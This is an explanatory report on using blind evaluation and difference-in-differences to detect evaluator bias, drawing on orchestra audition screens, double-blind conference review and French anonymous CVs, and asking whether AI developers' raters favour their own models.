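# Blind-audition designs for detecting evaluator bias, and whether they can show that AI developers' raters favour their own models

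## What can hiding the candidate tell us about the judge?

In a blind evaluation, evaluators do not know whose work they are assessing. Some orchestras place auditioning musicians behind a screen, and some examination boards replace names with numbers. The usual purpose is fairness to the candidate, but researchers can also use blind evaluation to study the evaluators. If evaluators knew the candidate's identity in some cases and not in others, comparing the two sets of verdicts can reveal whether identity swayed them. Economists have made such comparisons for musicians, students and authors. The same method could in principle be applied to the people who grade the outputs of AI models, many of whom work for a company whose models are among those they grade.

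In this report, an evaluator is anyone who issues a verdict, such as a mark, a ranking or a decision to hire. The item is what the verdict concerns, such as a performance, an essay or a chatbot's answer. Quality is whatever the evaluator is supposed to assess in the item, and identity covers the facts about its producer that are supposed not to count, such as sex, nationality or employer. Bias is a difference in verdict caused by identity when quality is the same. Goldin and Rouse (2000) took this approach to orchestras in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, where they asked whether a musician's sex counted apart from the sound of the performance and called the question of why it might count "another matter". The definition therefore covers both an evaluator who dislikes outsiders and one who merely assumes that graduates of a famous college write better and gives them the benefit of the doubt.

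### The subtraction

Suppose that the jurors for an essay prize all studied at Northfield College, and that half the entries come from Northfield students. With names on the essays, the Northfield entries average 74 marks out of 100 and the others 66. This doesn't show that the jurors are biased, because fair jurors could produce the same 8-mark gap if Northfield teaches writing well or if only its best students enter. Equal averages wouldn't show that the jurors are fair either, because they could result from heavy favouritism if Northfield's essays were really 8 marks worse.

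The organisers can separate these explanations by drawing half of each group's essays by lot and removing the names from those. The jurors mark everything, with these (invented) results:

| | Northfield | Elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names visible | 74 | 66 | 8 |
| Names hidden | 70 | 65 | 5 |

The estimate of bias is the gap under open grading minus the gap under blind grading:

(74 − 66) − (70 − 65) = 8 − 5 = 3 marks.

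Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences, meaning the change in one group's results between two conditions minus the change in another group's. Because names were removed at random, the named and unnamed essays from each group are equally good on average. Any quality gap between the groups therefore appears in both rows, and the subtraction removes it. Comparing down the columns gives the same answer, since a visible name adds 4 marks to a Northfield essay and 1 mark to any other, a difference of 3. The 1 mark that every essay gains may only mean that jurors are kinder to a person than to a number, and the subtraction removes that too.

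Studies with thousands of verdicts usually put the same calculation into an equation:

mark = a + b·N + g·V + d·(N × V),

where N is 1 for a Northfield essay and 0 for any other, and V is 1 when the name is visible and 0 when it is hidden. In the example a is 65, b is 5, g is 1 and d is 3, so d is the difference-in-differences. Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, fitted an equation of this form to Israeli school-leaving exams, with boys in the place of Northfield students. Goldin and Rouse fitted one to auditions, marking the presence of the screen instead of its absence, which only reverses the sign of d. The equation lets a researcher allow for other facts about the candidates. It also yields a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If individual marks scatter by about 10 around their average, the standard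 error of the 3-mark estimate is about 9 marks with 20 essays and about 0.9 with 2,000. The small contest could not tell favouritism from luck.

A gap of 5 marks remains among the anonymous essays, and the experiment doesn't explain it. Northfield's essays may be better, but the jurors also learned to write at Northfield and may prefer the kind of essay it teaches.

### Three conditions

The difference between blind and non-blind results isolates bias only if the items are equally good in both conditions, the screen hides nothing that matters except identity, and evaluators treat anonymous items neutrally.

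A lottery secures equal quality on average, but an institution that simply switches to blind evaluation one year has no such guarantee, because the new rule may change who applies. Suppose that anonymity encourages weaker writers from elsewhere to enter the essay prize, and the average of their group's anonymous essays falls from 65 to 62. The blind gap becomes 8 and the difference-in-differences becomes zero, even though the jurors are exactly as biased as before. This problem arises when one group's quality changes relative to the other's, not when standards rise or fall equally for both. Goldin and Rouse faced a similar problem. In their raw figures, women did relatively worse behind the screen, but the pattern mostly reversed when Goldin and Rouse followed the same musicians through both kinds of audition.

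The screen can hide too little. The external examiners in Lavy's study saw an identity number instead of a name, but the handwriting and the gendered verbs of Hebrew may still have hinted at a student's sex. Such leaks pull the estimate towards zero. If the jurors recognise the college behind a third of the anonymous essays and mark those as though the name were showing, the estimated effect falls from 3 marks to 2. A small estimate may therefore mean that the jurors are fair or that they can still tell whose work they are marking.

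The comparison can also fail when the blind and open verdicts concern different things. In Lavy's case, the open mark came from the student's own teacher, who might have let behaviour in class affect it, while the anonymous examiner saw only the exam script. Lavy had to assume that both exams measured the same skills in order to use the blind score as a stand-in for an unbiased teacher's mark, and he spent much of the paper defending that assumption.

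Neutrality is harder to check, since it concerns how evaluators behave when they know that something is missing. Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2012), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, arranged for a random share of students at Maastricht University to leave their names off their exams. They worried that graders might resent the unnamed exams, and four of the 33 graders who answered a survey admitted to being annoyed. They also considered that graders might mark an unnamed exam according to the chance that it came from a student they would favour. Similarly, a juror who knows that half the entries are from Northfield might give every anonymous essay half of the Northfield bonus.

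Neither habit biases the difference-in-differences if it affects all anonymous items alike, because an equal penalty or bonus leaves the blind gap unchanged. But either habit makes it impossible to tell whether the jurors favour their own college or mark down the others, because that requires the blind mark to be a neutral baseline. The main estimate becomes unreliable when jurors guess the college from the text. If they take every polished anonymous essay for a Northfield essay and reward it accordingly, part of the favouritism enters the blind marks, and the subtraction removes it along with the difference in quality.

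### Who grades AI models

Raters are people who grade or compare the outputs of AI models, and an AI judge is a language model that does the same work. In the simplest case, a rater sees a request with two replies and picks the better one.

Some raters are a developer's own staff. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its public account of pre-release tests, describes internal and external panels that scored how much the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic also uses crowd workers from outside platforms for preference selection and safety evaluation. OpenAI has "AI trainers" whose work is comparable to that of Google's thousands of quality raters, according to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, which relays reporting by 404 Media. Other raters are professionals hired for their expertise. PYMNTS's *AI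 Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, which place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models.

AI judges are cheaper than any of these. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from professional tasks, includes an experimental automated grader. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

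The grades feed into three sorts of decision. The one that uses the most of them is training. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. The developer combines the rankings where several raters saw the same output.
3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, a program that predicts how well any new output would score.
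4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

In this way, the model can acquire a preference that raters share. Grades also inform release decisions. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of the two models in-house, and it writes that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its risk determinations and launch decisions. In a safety test, favouritism would lower the danger score, so the direction of a bias depends on what the scale measures. Finally, grades appear in published comparisons. For *GDPval*, experts ranked work without knowing which model or person had produced it, and spent over an hour on the average comparison. The headline results are how often each model's work beat a human professional's.

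### Two meanings of "own kind"

An output's origin is the model that produced it and that model's developer. An in-house rater is employed, contracted or trained by the developer of one of the compared models. An outside rater has no tie to any developer in the comparison. The definition of an in-house rater covers two ties that can occur separately, belonging to the same company as the model and having been trained to the same standards.

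A rater can absorb a developer's standards without knowing which developer the work is for. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes a contract rater with the pseudonym Katya. She joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote model answers to sample questions and listed the criteria of a good answer. Nobody told her whose AI the work was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". She could hardly have favoured a company she could not name, but she was learning its standards and even writing them. Mercor's customers have included both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a rater on its platform may learn one developer's standards and later grade for its rival.

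Loyalty to the company can produce a label effect, which is the change in a grade caused by knowing or believing where the item comes from. Suppose an in-house rater gives an explanation of a mortgage contract 6 out of 7 when it carries the name of the rater's own developer, but would give the same text 5 under a rival's name. Only the label differs, so the extra point meets the definition of bias.

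Common training can produce a shared-taste effect, in which in-house raters give their developer's outputs extra credit even when they do not know the origin. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) shows how this could arise. The company announced that it would use the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, as guidelines for its researchers and AI trainers, and would explore how far models could learn from it directly. In one example, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband. The ideal reply first asks for some shared memories, while the non-ideal one writes the card at once. A rater who has studied that example will tend to prefer asking first, and so will a model trained to the same standard. In an unlabelled comparison, the rater would then give OpenAI's model extra credit without considering who made it. An outside rater who just wanted a card might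 choose the other reply.

The likely strength of this effect depends on how a developer picks and instructs its raters. Coyne uses "extension" for the approach of having raters reproduce the designers' judgments, and his main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022. Its researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by agreement with their own rankings, with 75% as a soft threshold. Anthropic's researchers, in a paper of the same year, did not select for agreement and mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless". That reduces the influence of guidelines on raters. The raters' tastes could still match the model's output, because a model trained on a pool of raters acquires that pool's tastes, and the same people may grade its successor.

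If the true quality gap between a developer's outputs and a rival's (Q), the shared-taste effect (T) and the label effect (L) simply add up, in-house raters report a gap of Q + T + L under open grading and Q + T under blind grading. Subtracting the blind gap from the open gap gives L, so the estimate leaves out T as well as Q. With invented values of 0.2 for Q, 0.3 for T and 0.1 for L on a 7-point scale, hiding the labels reduces the developer's reported lead from 0.6 to 0.5, when the true lead is 0.2. Even perfect blinding removes only the label effect, and real blinding may not remove all of it, since a model's style can reveal its identity. *WorkFactory* (2026) prints instructions that forbid an AI judge to infer a model's identity from style, which suggests that style does hold clues.

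Whether shared taste is a fault depends on what the grades are for. A developer that hires raters to extend its own judgment into training wants them to share its taste. Shared taste becomes a problem when grades from the same people support a public claim that the developer's model is better than a rival's, because readers will take the claim to be about quality in general. The developer cannot detect the effect by checking its raters against one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about a different distortion, the effect of sustained strain on raters, which a check cannot detect if its data come from the same affected pool. Estimating T requires outside raters or a reference standard, meaning a measure of quality that does not come from the evaluators under test.

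## What did the orchestra study find, and how firm is it?

Before the 1970s, the music directors of the leading American orchestras largely handpicked their players, and most of the contenders were male students of a small group of teachers. Over the next two decades, most major orchestras gave their members seats on hiring committees and began advertising vacancies, so a post that might once have drawn fewer than 20 candidates often drew more than 100. Nearly all of them also began to hide candidates behind a screen. None of the five highest-ranked orchestras had more than 12% women until about 1980. By the late 1990s, women made up 35% of the New York Philharmonic, which for decades had generally had none.

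The screen may have had little to do with this, since women were entering many professions at the time. Goldin and Rouse could try to isolate the screen's effect because orchestras adopted it in different years and for different audition stages. Boston began in 1952, most others followed between the early 1970s and the late 1980s, and Cleveland still had no screen when the study appeared. So in many years, some juries could see the candidates while others could not.

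An orchestra audition has a preliminary round, often a semifinal, and a final. Goldin and Rouse obtained the audition records of eight orchestras from the late 1950s to 1995, covering 7,065 musicians in 588 rounds. The data contain 14,121 person-rounds, each of which is one musician's appearance in one round, and include whether the jury advanced the musician or, in a final, awarded the job. Juries used a screen in 84% of the preliminary rounds but in only 17% of the finals, which the music director almost always attends. Goldin and Rouse also collected the rosters of 11 orchestras, which list who got the jobs but not who else tried for them.

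Their equation for the audition records is the one from the essay prize with new labels:

P = a + b·F + g·B + d·(F × B) + controls,

where P is the probability that the jury advances the musician, F is 1 for a woman, and B is 1 for a round with a screen. The screen changes men's chances by g and women's by g + d, so a positive d means that women gain on men when the jury can't see them. The controls include the year, the number of competitors and how often the musician had auditioned before.

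The estimate of d would be misleading if orchestras already friendlier to women had adopted screens first. Goldin and Rouse checked whether the share of women in an orchestra predicted when it adopted the screen, and found a very small, statistically insignificant relation.

### Could the jury tell who was playing?

Goldin and Rouse argue that the screen hid the identity of nearly every candidate, unlike anonymous peer review. A referee reads a whole paper, with its style, methods and citations, and can often guess the author. An orchestral candidate plays short set excerpts for 5 to 10 minutes, which leaves little room for a personal style. The musicians and personnel managers they interviewed said that jurors could not identify most players and that those who tried to guess were usually wrong. Even a juror who guessed correctly would have had to persuade the rest of the committee. Some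 orchestras laid a carpet to muffle footsteps that could reveal a candidate's sex. In others, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the footsteps himself.

This is testimony from people in the trade, and French musicians' accounts are more mixed. In *À l'aveugle ?* (roughly, "Blind?"), Ravet, Hatzipetrou-Andronikou and colleagues (2025) report anecdotes of juries getting round the screen, in one case using a mirrored ceiling. Women who auditioned in the early years recalled wearing clumping shoes and keeping silent when a juror called out "bonjour". French orchestras now often forbid candidates to warm up on stage, because a few freely chosen notes could identify them. That rule suggests that some players are recognisable by ear, though perhaps only when they choose what to play.

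Leaks normally shrink the estimate, so they are no reason to distrust a positive result. Ravet and colleagues also report that juries find it easier to cut off a player they can't see, sometimes after barely a minute. This matters only if they do it more to one sex than to the other.

### Why the raw figures point the other way

In the raw records, women do worse relative to men behind the screen. In preliminary rounds with no semifinal to follow, women's success rate was 4.8 percentage points below men's when the jury used a screen and 1.2 points above men's when it did not, a difference of −6.0 points. The difference is also negative in semifinals and finals. Controls for instrument, year and orchestra do not change this. The controlled estimate for those preliminaries is −6.7 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is statistically firmer than the positive results that made the study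 famous.

Goldin and Rouse attribute these figures to a change in who applied, although at face value they would mean that juries favoured the women they could see. In a hypothetical example, 100 strong women audition for a biased jury and 20 pass. After the orchestra puts up a screen, the same 100 return and 30 pass. Another 150 weaker female players, who had thought it pointless to try before, also audition, and 15 pass. The women's success rate falls from 20% to 18% (45 out of 250), even though each strong woman's chance has risen from 20% to 30%.

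The explanation is plausible, but Goldin and Rouse had little direct evidence for it. In the preliminaries without a semifinal, women made up 37% of candidates in screened rounds and 33% in open ones. Part of that difference may be due to timing, since screened rounds tended to take place later, when more women were auditioning anyway. Goldin and Rouse concede in a footnote that they could not show empirically that the screen had changed the pool of female applicants. They inferred it from their results when they followed individual musicians.

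### The same musicians, heard both ways

To follow individuals, Goldin and Rouse replaced the single constant a in the equation with a separate constant for each musician, which economists call an individual fixed effect. A musician's constant absorbs everything about her that stays the same from one audition to the next, including her sex and her lasting ability. The estimate of d then comes only from musicians who played the same kind of round both with and without a screen. It compares these women's average change with these men's.

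For preliminaries without a semifinal, the success rates of these musicians were as follows. The counts in brackets follow from the published percentages.

| | With screen | Without screen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28.6% (32 of 112) | 19.3% (18 of 93) | +9.3 |
| Men | 20.2% (50 of 247) | 22.5% (42 of 187) | −2.3 |

The difference-in-differences is 9.3 − (−2.3) = 11.6 percentage points in women's favour. Women's success rate was about one and a half times as high with the screen as without it (28.6 ÷ 19.3 = 1.48), which matches the study's much-quoted claim that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. But the counts are small, and the women's gain would have vanished if juries had passed 22 of the women behind the screen instead of 32.

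The evidence from the finals is even thinner. The study's headline claim is that the screen multiplied a woman's chance of winning severalfold. In the raw figures for musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen, women won 4 of 17 attempts with a screen and 2 of 23 without. Men won none of 12 attempts with a screen and 2 of 15 without.

Goldin and Rouse then estimated d with individual fixed effects and the other controls. A positive number in the table means that women gained relative to men behind the screen. The second column counts the person-rounds of musicians who played that kind of round both with and without the screen.

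| Round | Person-rounds | Estimate (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | 639 | +11.1 | 6.7 |
| Preliminary before a semifinal | 55 | −2.5 | 25.1 |
| Semifinal | 223 | −23.5 | 13.3 |
| Final | 67 | +33.1 | 18.1 |

The study covers 14,121 person-rounds, but one of its main results rests on only 639 of them and another on 67. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which requires it to be about twice its standard error. None of the four estimates meets this standard. The preliminary estimate is 1.7 standard errors from zero and the final-round estimate is 1.8, and chance alone would produce estimates at least that far from zero about 10% and 7% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting an 11-point effect, the study would have needed nearly three times as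 many person-rounds from musicians heard both with and without a screen.

Goldin and Rouse nevertheless call both positive effects significant. The p-values they print under these estimates, 0.063 for the preliminaries and 0.042 for the finals, come from a different test, which checks whether g + d is zero. That sum measures how a woman's own chances changed with the screen, without comparing her to men. If juries were more lenient towards players they could not see, this test would give a significant result for women even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

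Another of their regressions shows how much the two tests can differ. According to a note in the study, the open preliminaries in the comparison of musicians heard both ways came from only one orchestra, whose jury may have been unusually hard on women. Goldin and Rouse therefore took the three orchestras that had changed their procedures and added a constant for each, so that they were comparing the same musician at the same orchestra before and after it adopted the screen. This sample had 1,776 person-rounds. Women gained 4.1 points relative to men, with a standard error of 3.9. The test of women's own chances gave a probability below 0.001, because in this regression men and women alike were about 40 points more likely to advance from behind a screen. The screen itself can hardly have caused so large an increase. The regression does not distinguish preliminaries from semifinals and finals,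 so the 40 points may largely reflect differences in how many candidates advance from each round.

Without the constants for the orchestras, the estimate for the same three orchestras is 4.4, so the constants explain little of the drop from 11.1 to 4.1. This regression pools all the rounds, including semifinals, where women did worse behind the screen. Goldin and Rouse found that semifinal result in every period, instrument and orchestra they checked. They suggest that committees wanted more women in the finals and could favour them only when they could see which candidates were women. That may be right, but it would mean that the same juries discriminated against women in one round and in favour of them in the next, and the study contains no independent evidence that they did.

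Following the same musicians corrects for differences in who applies only if their ability stays constant. If women who moved from open to screened auditions were improving faster than the men who did, d would include that difference. Goldin and Rouse added controls for the number of past auditions and the years between them, and the results barely changed. Researchers studying AI outputs can avoid this problem by showing the same text to some raters with its label and to others without it.

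One check strengthens the result for preliminary rounds. Goldin and Rouse had inferred most musicians' sex from their first names, and mistakes would have pulled the estimates towards zero. When they used census figures on how often each name belongs to a woman, the preliminary-round estimate rose to 13.9 points with a standard error of 6.6, which passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The negative semifinal estimate also passed, while the estimate for finals fell by half, to 16.0 with a standard error of 17.1.

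The evidence on actual hiring is weaker. Across whole auditions, the screen raised a woman's chance of getting the job by about 1 percentage point relative to a man's, with a standard error of 1.3 points. That would be a large effect if it were real, because fewer than 3% of candidates win. In the roster data, screens raised the probability that a new player was a woman by an estimated 7.5 points, but the underlying coefficient is only 1.3 times its standard error. From the 7.5-point estimate, Goldin and Rouse calculated that screens could explain 30% of the rise in women's share of new hires and possibly 25% of the rise in their share of all players. Their 1997 working paper gave ranges of 30% to 55% and 25% to 46%, so the published figures are at or near the bottom of those ranges.

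### The criticism of 2019 and the reply

Public criticism of the study came mainly in 2019. In the blog post *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, Pallesen, a scientist, wrote that the study had 1,388 citations and that he had never heard anyone question it. He pointed out that in the raw figures men did better than women behind the screen, though he accepted that a change in applicants might explain this. He considered the samples of musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen too small to support any conclusion. He also noted that the table of fixed-effects results contains at least eight tests, so one low probability is unsurprising. He applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a probability by the number of tests, and this raised the probability for finals from 0.042 to 0.33.

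Multiplying by eight is harsh, since the table gives two estimates for each of only four kinds of round. Multiplying by four would give 0.17, which is still far from significant. Pallesen went too far in concluding that the study offers no statistically significant evidence at all, given the check with census names. But that check was one of many, and correcting for their number would weaken it too.

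The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote about Pallesen's post, saying he could not at first work out where the 50% came from. He objected to "making a big deal about point estimates when the standard errors are so large" (quoted in Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*). Goldin and Rouse had written that almost all their estimates were "economically significant", meaning large enough to matter. Gelman replied that small, noisy samples produce big numbers anyway (quoted in Hot Air, 2019). In the finals, for example, the standard error was 18 points, so a screen that made no difference would still appear to have an effect of more than 18 points, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time.

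Goldin responded in an interview with the columnist Faye Flam, published in The Japan Times (2019). She said that the 50% figure came from isolating musicians who had applied to both kinds of audition, and that it applied only to certain stages. This is a fair reply to people who had turned the figure into a general claim about women's chances of being hired, as Reason itself did when it described a 50% rise in "female auditioners' odds" without mentioning the round. Her reply does not address Gelman's complaint about the standard errors, and Flam called his criticism of the paper's clarity fair. Flam also noted, correctly, that noisy data do not prove the absence of discrimination. The 95% confidence interval for the preliminaries, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −2 to +24 points, so it includes both no effect and an effect twice as large as the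 headline estimate.

Reanalysing the original audition records might narrow the disagreement, but they are confidential and Goldin and Rouse could not share them. Later researchers have had to use the public rosters or find new auditions.

### Asian musicians and French orchestras

Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, rebuilt most of the roster data and asked whether screens had also helped Asian musicians, whom they identified by surname. They wrote to orchestra archives and established when eight of the 11 orchestras had introduced the screen. They compared each orchestra with itself over time, allowing for the general year-to-year rise in Asian players. Asian musicians' share of an orchestra was 0.57 percentage points higher in years with blind auditions, with a standard error of 0.14. That is about half a player in an orchestra of 100, at a time when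 few orchestras had more than five or six Asian members. In a separate analysis of new hires, orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians with blind auditions as without.

These estimates are several times their standard errors, but they are probably less precise than they look. An orchestra's membership changes little from year to year, so 463 yearly observations of a few orchestras contain far less information than 463 independent observations.

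The larger gap is that Fang and O'Flaherty have no data on who auditioned. If the screen encouraged more Asian musicians to apply, orchestras could have hired more of them without any juror judging differently. Fang and O'Flaherty acknowledge this and argue that such a rise would still reflect a fall in discrimination, since musicians who expect unfair treatment may not pay to travel to an audition. That is a reasonable view of discrimination in a labour market, but it does not help detect bias in evaluators, because it counts a change in candidates' expectations as a change in jurors' verdicts. In the American data on women, accounting for who applied reversed the sign of the result.

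The most informative new evidence comes from *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, for which Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) collected records of 322 competitions at 13 orchestras in France between 2001 and 2021. They suspected that juries favour whichever sex usually plays the instrument, which would put women at a disadvantage on the trombone and men on the harp. They therefore added a third difference to the usual two, testing whether the screen's effect on women relative to men depends on what share of the instrument's orchestral players are women. They excluded first rounds, which mostly weed out weak candidates, and rounds whose candidates an earlier jury had already seen. To count each musician only once, they drew one performance per musician at random, which left 1,339 performances.

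The screen's effect depended on the instrument's share of women, and the coefficient for this is 2.6 times its standard error. Parodi and colleagues estimate that removing the screen cuts a woman's odds of advancing, relative to a man's, to about a third on an instrument with 10% women, but multiplies them by about 3.6 on one with 75% women. The effect disappears at around 40%. Behind the screen, the rarer sex did better. The researchers suggest that only the best and most determined of that sex stay with an instrument that others think unsuited to them.

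If American juries behaved the same way, a single d for all instruments would average biases in opposite directions, which could largely cancel out. An estimate near zero would therefore be poor evidence that individual juries were fair.

But the French result depends on an assumption that Goldin and Rouse did not need. With one performance per musician, Parodi and colleagues compare different people with and without a screen, so they must assume that musicians do not choose competitions based on whether there is a screen. They argue that permanent posts are so rare that players enter every competition they can. Yet two-thirds of the musicians in their records entered only one, though the archives of 13 orchestras out of about 30 will have missed many applications. Restricting the analysis to candidates who had just passed a blind round removes the weakest players but cannot guarantee that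 those who remain are equally good in both conditions.

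## When does removing a name measure something other than bias?

Unlike an orchestra, a conference can have the same work judged both with and without its author's name. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports such a test at a computer science conference on web search and data mining that had always shown reviewers the authors' names. A gap between blind and open verdicts can have causes other than favouritism, although these results look like favouritism towards famous people and institutions. Two trials with job applicants show that some of those other causes are very different from prejudice.

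### Famous names at a conference

Tomkins and colleagues divided 242 reviewers at random into two equal groups, one of which saw the names. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, although 47 papers ended up with three reviews instead of four. The average blind score served as the measure of a paper's quality. The question was then whether open reviewers, meaning those who saw the names, were more likely to recommend a famous author's paper than an unknown author's paper with the same blind score. In simplified form, the equation was

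log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b·Q + c·F,

where p is the probability that an open reviewer recommends acceptance, Q is the blind score, and F is 1 for a paper with a famous author and 0 for any other. The full equation has a term like c·F for each characteristic of interest. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each characteristic multiplies the odds of a recommendation by a fixed factor.

| Paper has an author who is | Papers | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a recommendation |
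|---|---|---|---|
| at a top company | 90 | 2.10 | 25% |
| famous | 81 | 1.63 | 21% |
| at a top university | 135 | 1.58 | 20% |

The last column is calculated from the published coefficients for a paper with an average blind score. Such a paper has a 14% chance if it has none of the characteristics in the equation. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. A famous author was one with at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications in all. All three effects are statistically significant. Papers with a female author did slightly worse with open reviewers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

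Starting in 2018, the conference hid the names from all its reviewers. *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of the research, still cites the experiment as evidence that an author's affiliation can influence reviewers.

### How fair reviewers can set off the alarm

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this method can find bias even when every reviewer is fair. One reason is that blind scores measure quality poorly. The scores from two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement.

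Suppose that a large company's papers deserve 7 out of 10 on average and other papers deserve 5, and that half of the variation in blind scores within each group is luck. One paper from each group gets a blind score of 6. The company's paper scored below its group's average, so it probably had bad luck, and the best estimate of what it deserves is 6.5. The other paper probably had good luck and deserves about 5.5. Reviewers who see the names but ignore them will therefore rate the company's paper 1 point higher on average, and that point will appear in the equation as an effect of the company's name.

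This error does not affect the subtraction used for the essay prize. The company's papers lead by 2 points under both blind and open grading, so the difference-in-differences is zero. The error arises when researchers use noisy blind scores to decide which papers are equally good.

In simulations without any bias, Stelmakh and colleagues found that a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time could do so half the time or more. Noise in the blind scores inflated this rate even when the simulated blind reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.6, much higher than that of real blind reviewers. Adding more papers raised the rate further, because the standard error shrinks while the spurious gap stays the same.

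Stelmakh and colleagues did not set out to prove or disprove the original findings, and noise may explain only part of them. The 0.38 correlation allows a rough estimate of how much. For noise alone to produce the whole company effect, the companies' papers would need a very large lead over the others in the blind scores, almost 0.9 standard deviations. But a lead of less than 0.2 would be enough to make the effects for universities and famous authors statistically insignificant. The company effect is the most robust of the three and would stay significant up to a lead of about 0.4.

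Bidding also makes the results harder to interpret. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and open reviewers could see the names while bidding. They bid for fewer papers than blind reviewers did (20 on average, against 25), and their bids leaned slightly towards papers from top universities and companies. If reviewers who seek out famous authors are lenient with everyone, famous authors will get kinder open reviews even if no reviewer changes a verdict because of a name. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledged that this could affect their results.

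Stelmakh and colleagues therefore propose a different experiment. All reviewers bid on papers without seeing names. The organisers assign two reviewers to each paper, then randomly choose which of the two will see who wrote it. Each reviewer contributes only one verdict to the analysis, so one person's habits cannot count several times.

Their main test, called DISAGREEMENT, uses only the papers on which the two reviewers disagreed. If names have no effect, the open reviewer should be the one in favour about as often for company papers as for other papers. Suppose the reviewers disagree about 40 company papers and 60 others, and the open reviewer favours 28 of the 40 (70%) and 27 of the 60 (45%). To check whether chance could explain the 25-point difference, a researcher shuffles the "company" labels among the 100 papers thousands of times. A difference at least this large would appear in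 only 2% or 3% of the shuffles, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researcher needs no measure of quality, because both reviewers read the same paper.

A second test, COUNTING, also includes the pairs who agreed, and amounts to a difference-in-differences in acceptance rates. The choice between the tests matters if seeing names makes reviewers more lenient towards everybody. If it doubles every paper's odds of acceptance, a weak paper's chance rises from 10% to 18% and a borderline paper's from 50% to 67%. When the company's papers are borderline and the rest are weak, the difference-in-differences is then more than 8 points, although nobody favours the company. DISAGREEMENT gives the right answer here, but it can raise false alarms when leniency adds the same number of percentage points to every paper's chance. COUNTING handles that case. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that no test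 can both limit false alarms and reliably detect bias in both cases.

A later experiment suggests that noise and favouritism occur together. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* compared blind and open reviews of the same 530 conference submissions. The top-rated submissions under the two systems overlapped by only 40%, which the researchers attribute partly to noise. Reviewers who could see the authors' names still favoured papers with more senior coauthors.

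### Anonymous CVs in France

In 2006 France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. The state employment agency instead ran a voluntary trial in 2009 and 2010, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. The agency picked suitable applicants for each vacancy, and a lottery decided whether the firm received their CVs with or without personal details. Minority applicants were immigrants, immigrants' children or residents of deprived neighbourhoods.

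Minority applicants fared worse when CVs were anonymous. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research network to which the three economists belong, reports that minority applicants were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary CVs, and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that a minority applicant's chance of an interview fell from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 22, while other applicants' chances rose from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 6. If the result is read as a measure of bias, it means that employers who could see the personal details favoured minority applicants by more than 10 points.

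One explanation is the mix of firms that took part. The agency invited firms with more than 50 employees that had asked it to screen applicants, and 62% accepted. When they used ordinary CVs, the participating firms interviewed and hired more minority applicants than the firms that declined. The lottery gives a fair comparison among the participating firms but little evidence about those that declined, which may include the firms most inclined to discriminate. An audit of AI developers' raters would have the same weakness if only willing developers joined.

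The other explanation is that the anonymous CVs lacked context. Behaghel and colleagues found that participating firms gave less weight to interruptions in a minority applicant's work history. An employer could have a good reason for this. In 2009, 15% of immigrants in France were unemployed, compared with 8% of everyone else, so a gap in a CV may reveal less about an immigrant's ability.

An invented example shows the effect. Half of all applicants are capable, whatever their background. In the majority, 10% of capable applicants and 30% of the rest have a long gap in their work history. In the minority, where work is harder to find, the figures are 40% and 50%. An employer who sees a gap should then put the chance that the applicant is capable at 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25% for someone from the majority and 40 ÷ (40 + 50) = 44% for someone from the minority. If a fifth of applicants belong to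 the minority and the CVs are anonymous, the figure for anyone with a gap is

(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40) ÷ (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90) = 16 ÷ 50 = 32%.

Anonymity costs the minority applicant 12 points, although the employer prefers neither group.

The French data cannot show that employers reasoned this way. A firm that wanted to hire more minority applicants would also overlook gaps in their CVs, as J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* points out. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how well the people hired did their jobs. The agency removed the address, sex, age, photograph and family details along with the name, so the trial measures the combined effect of removing them all.

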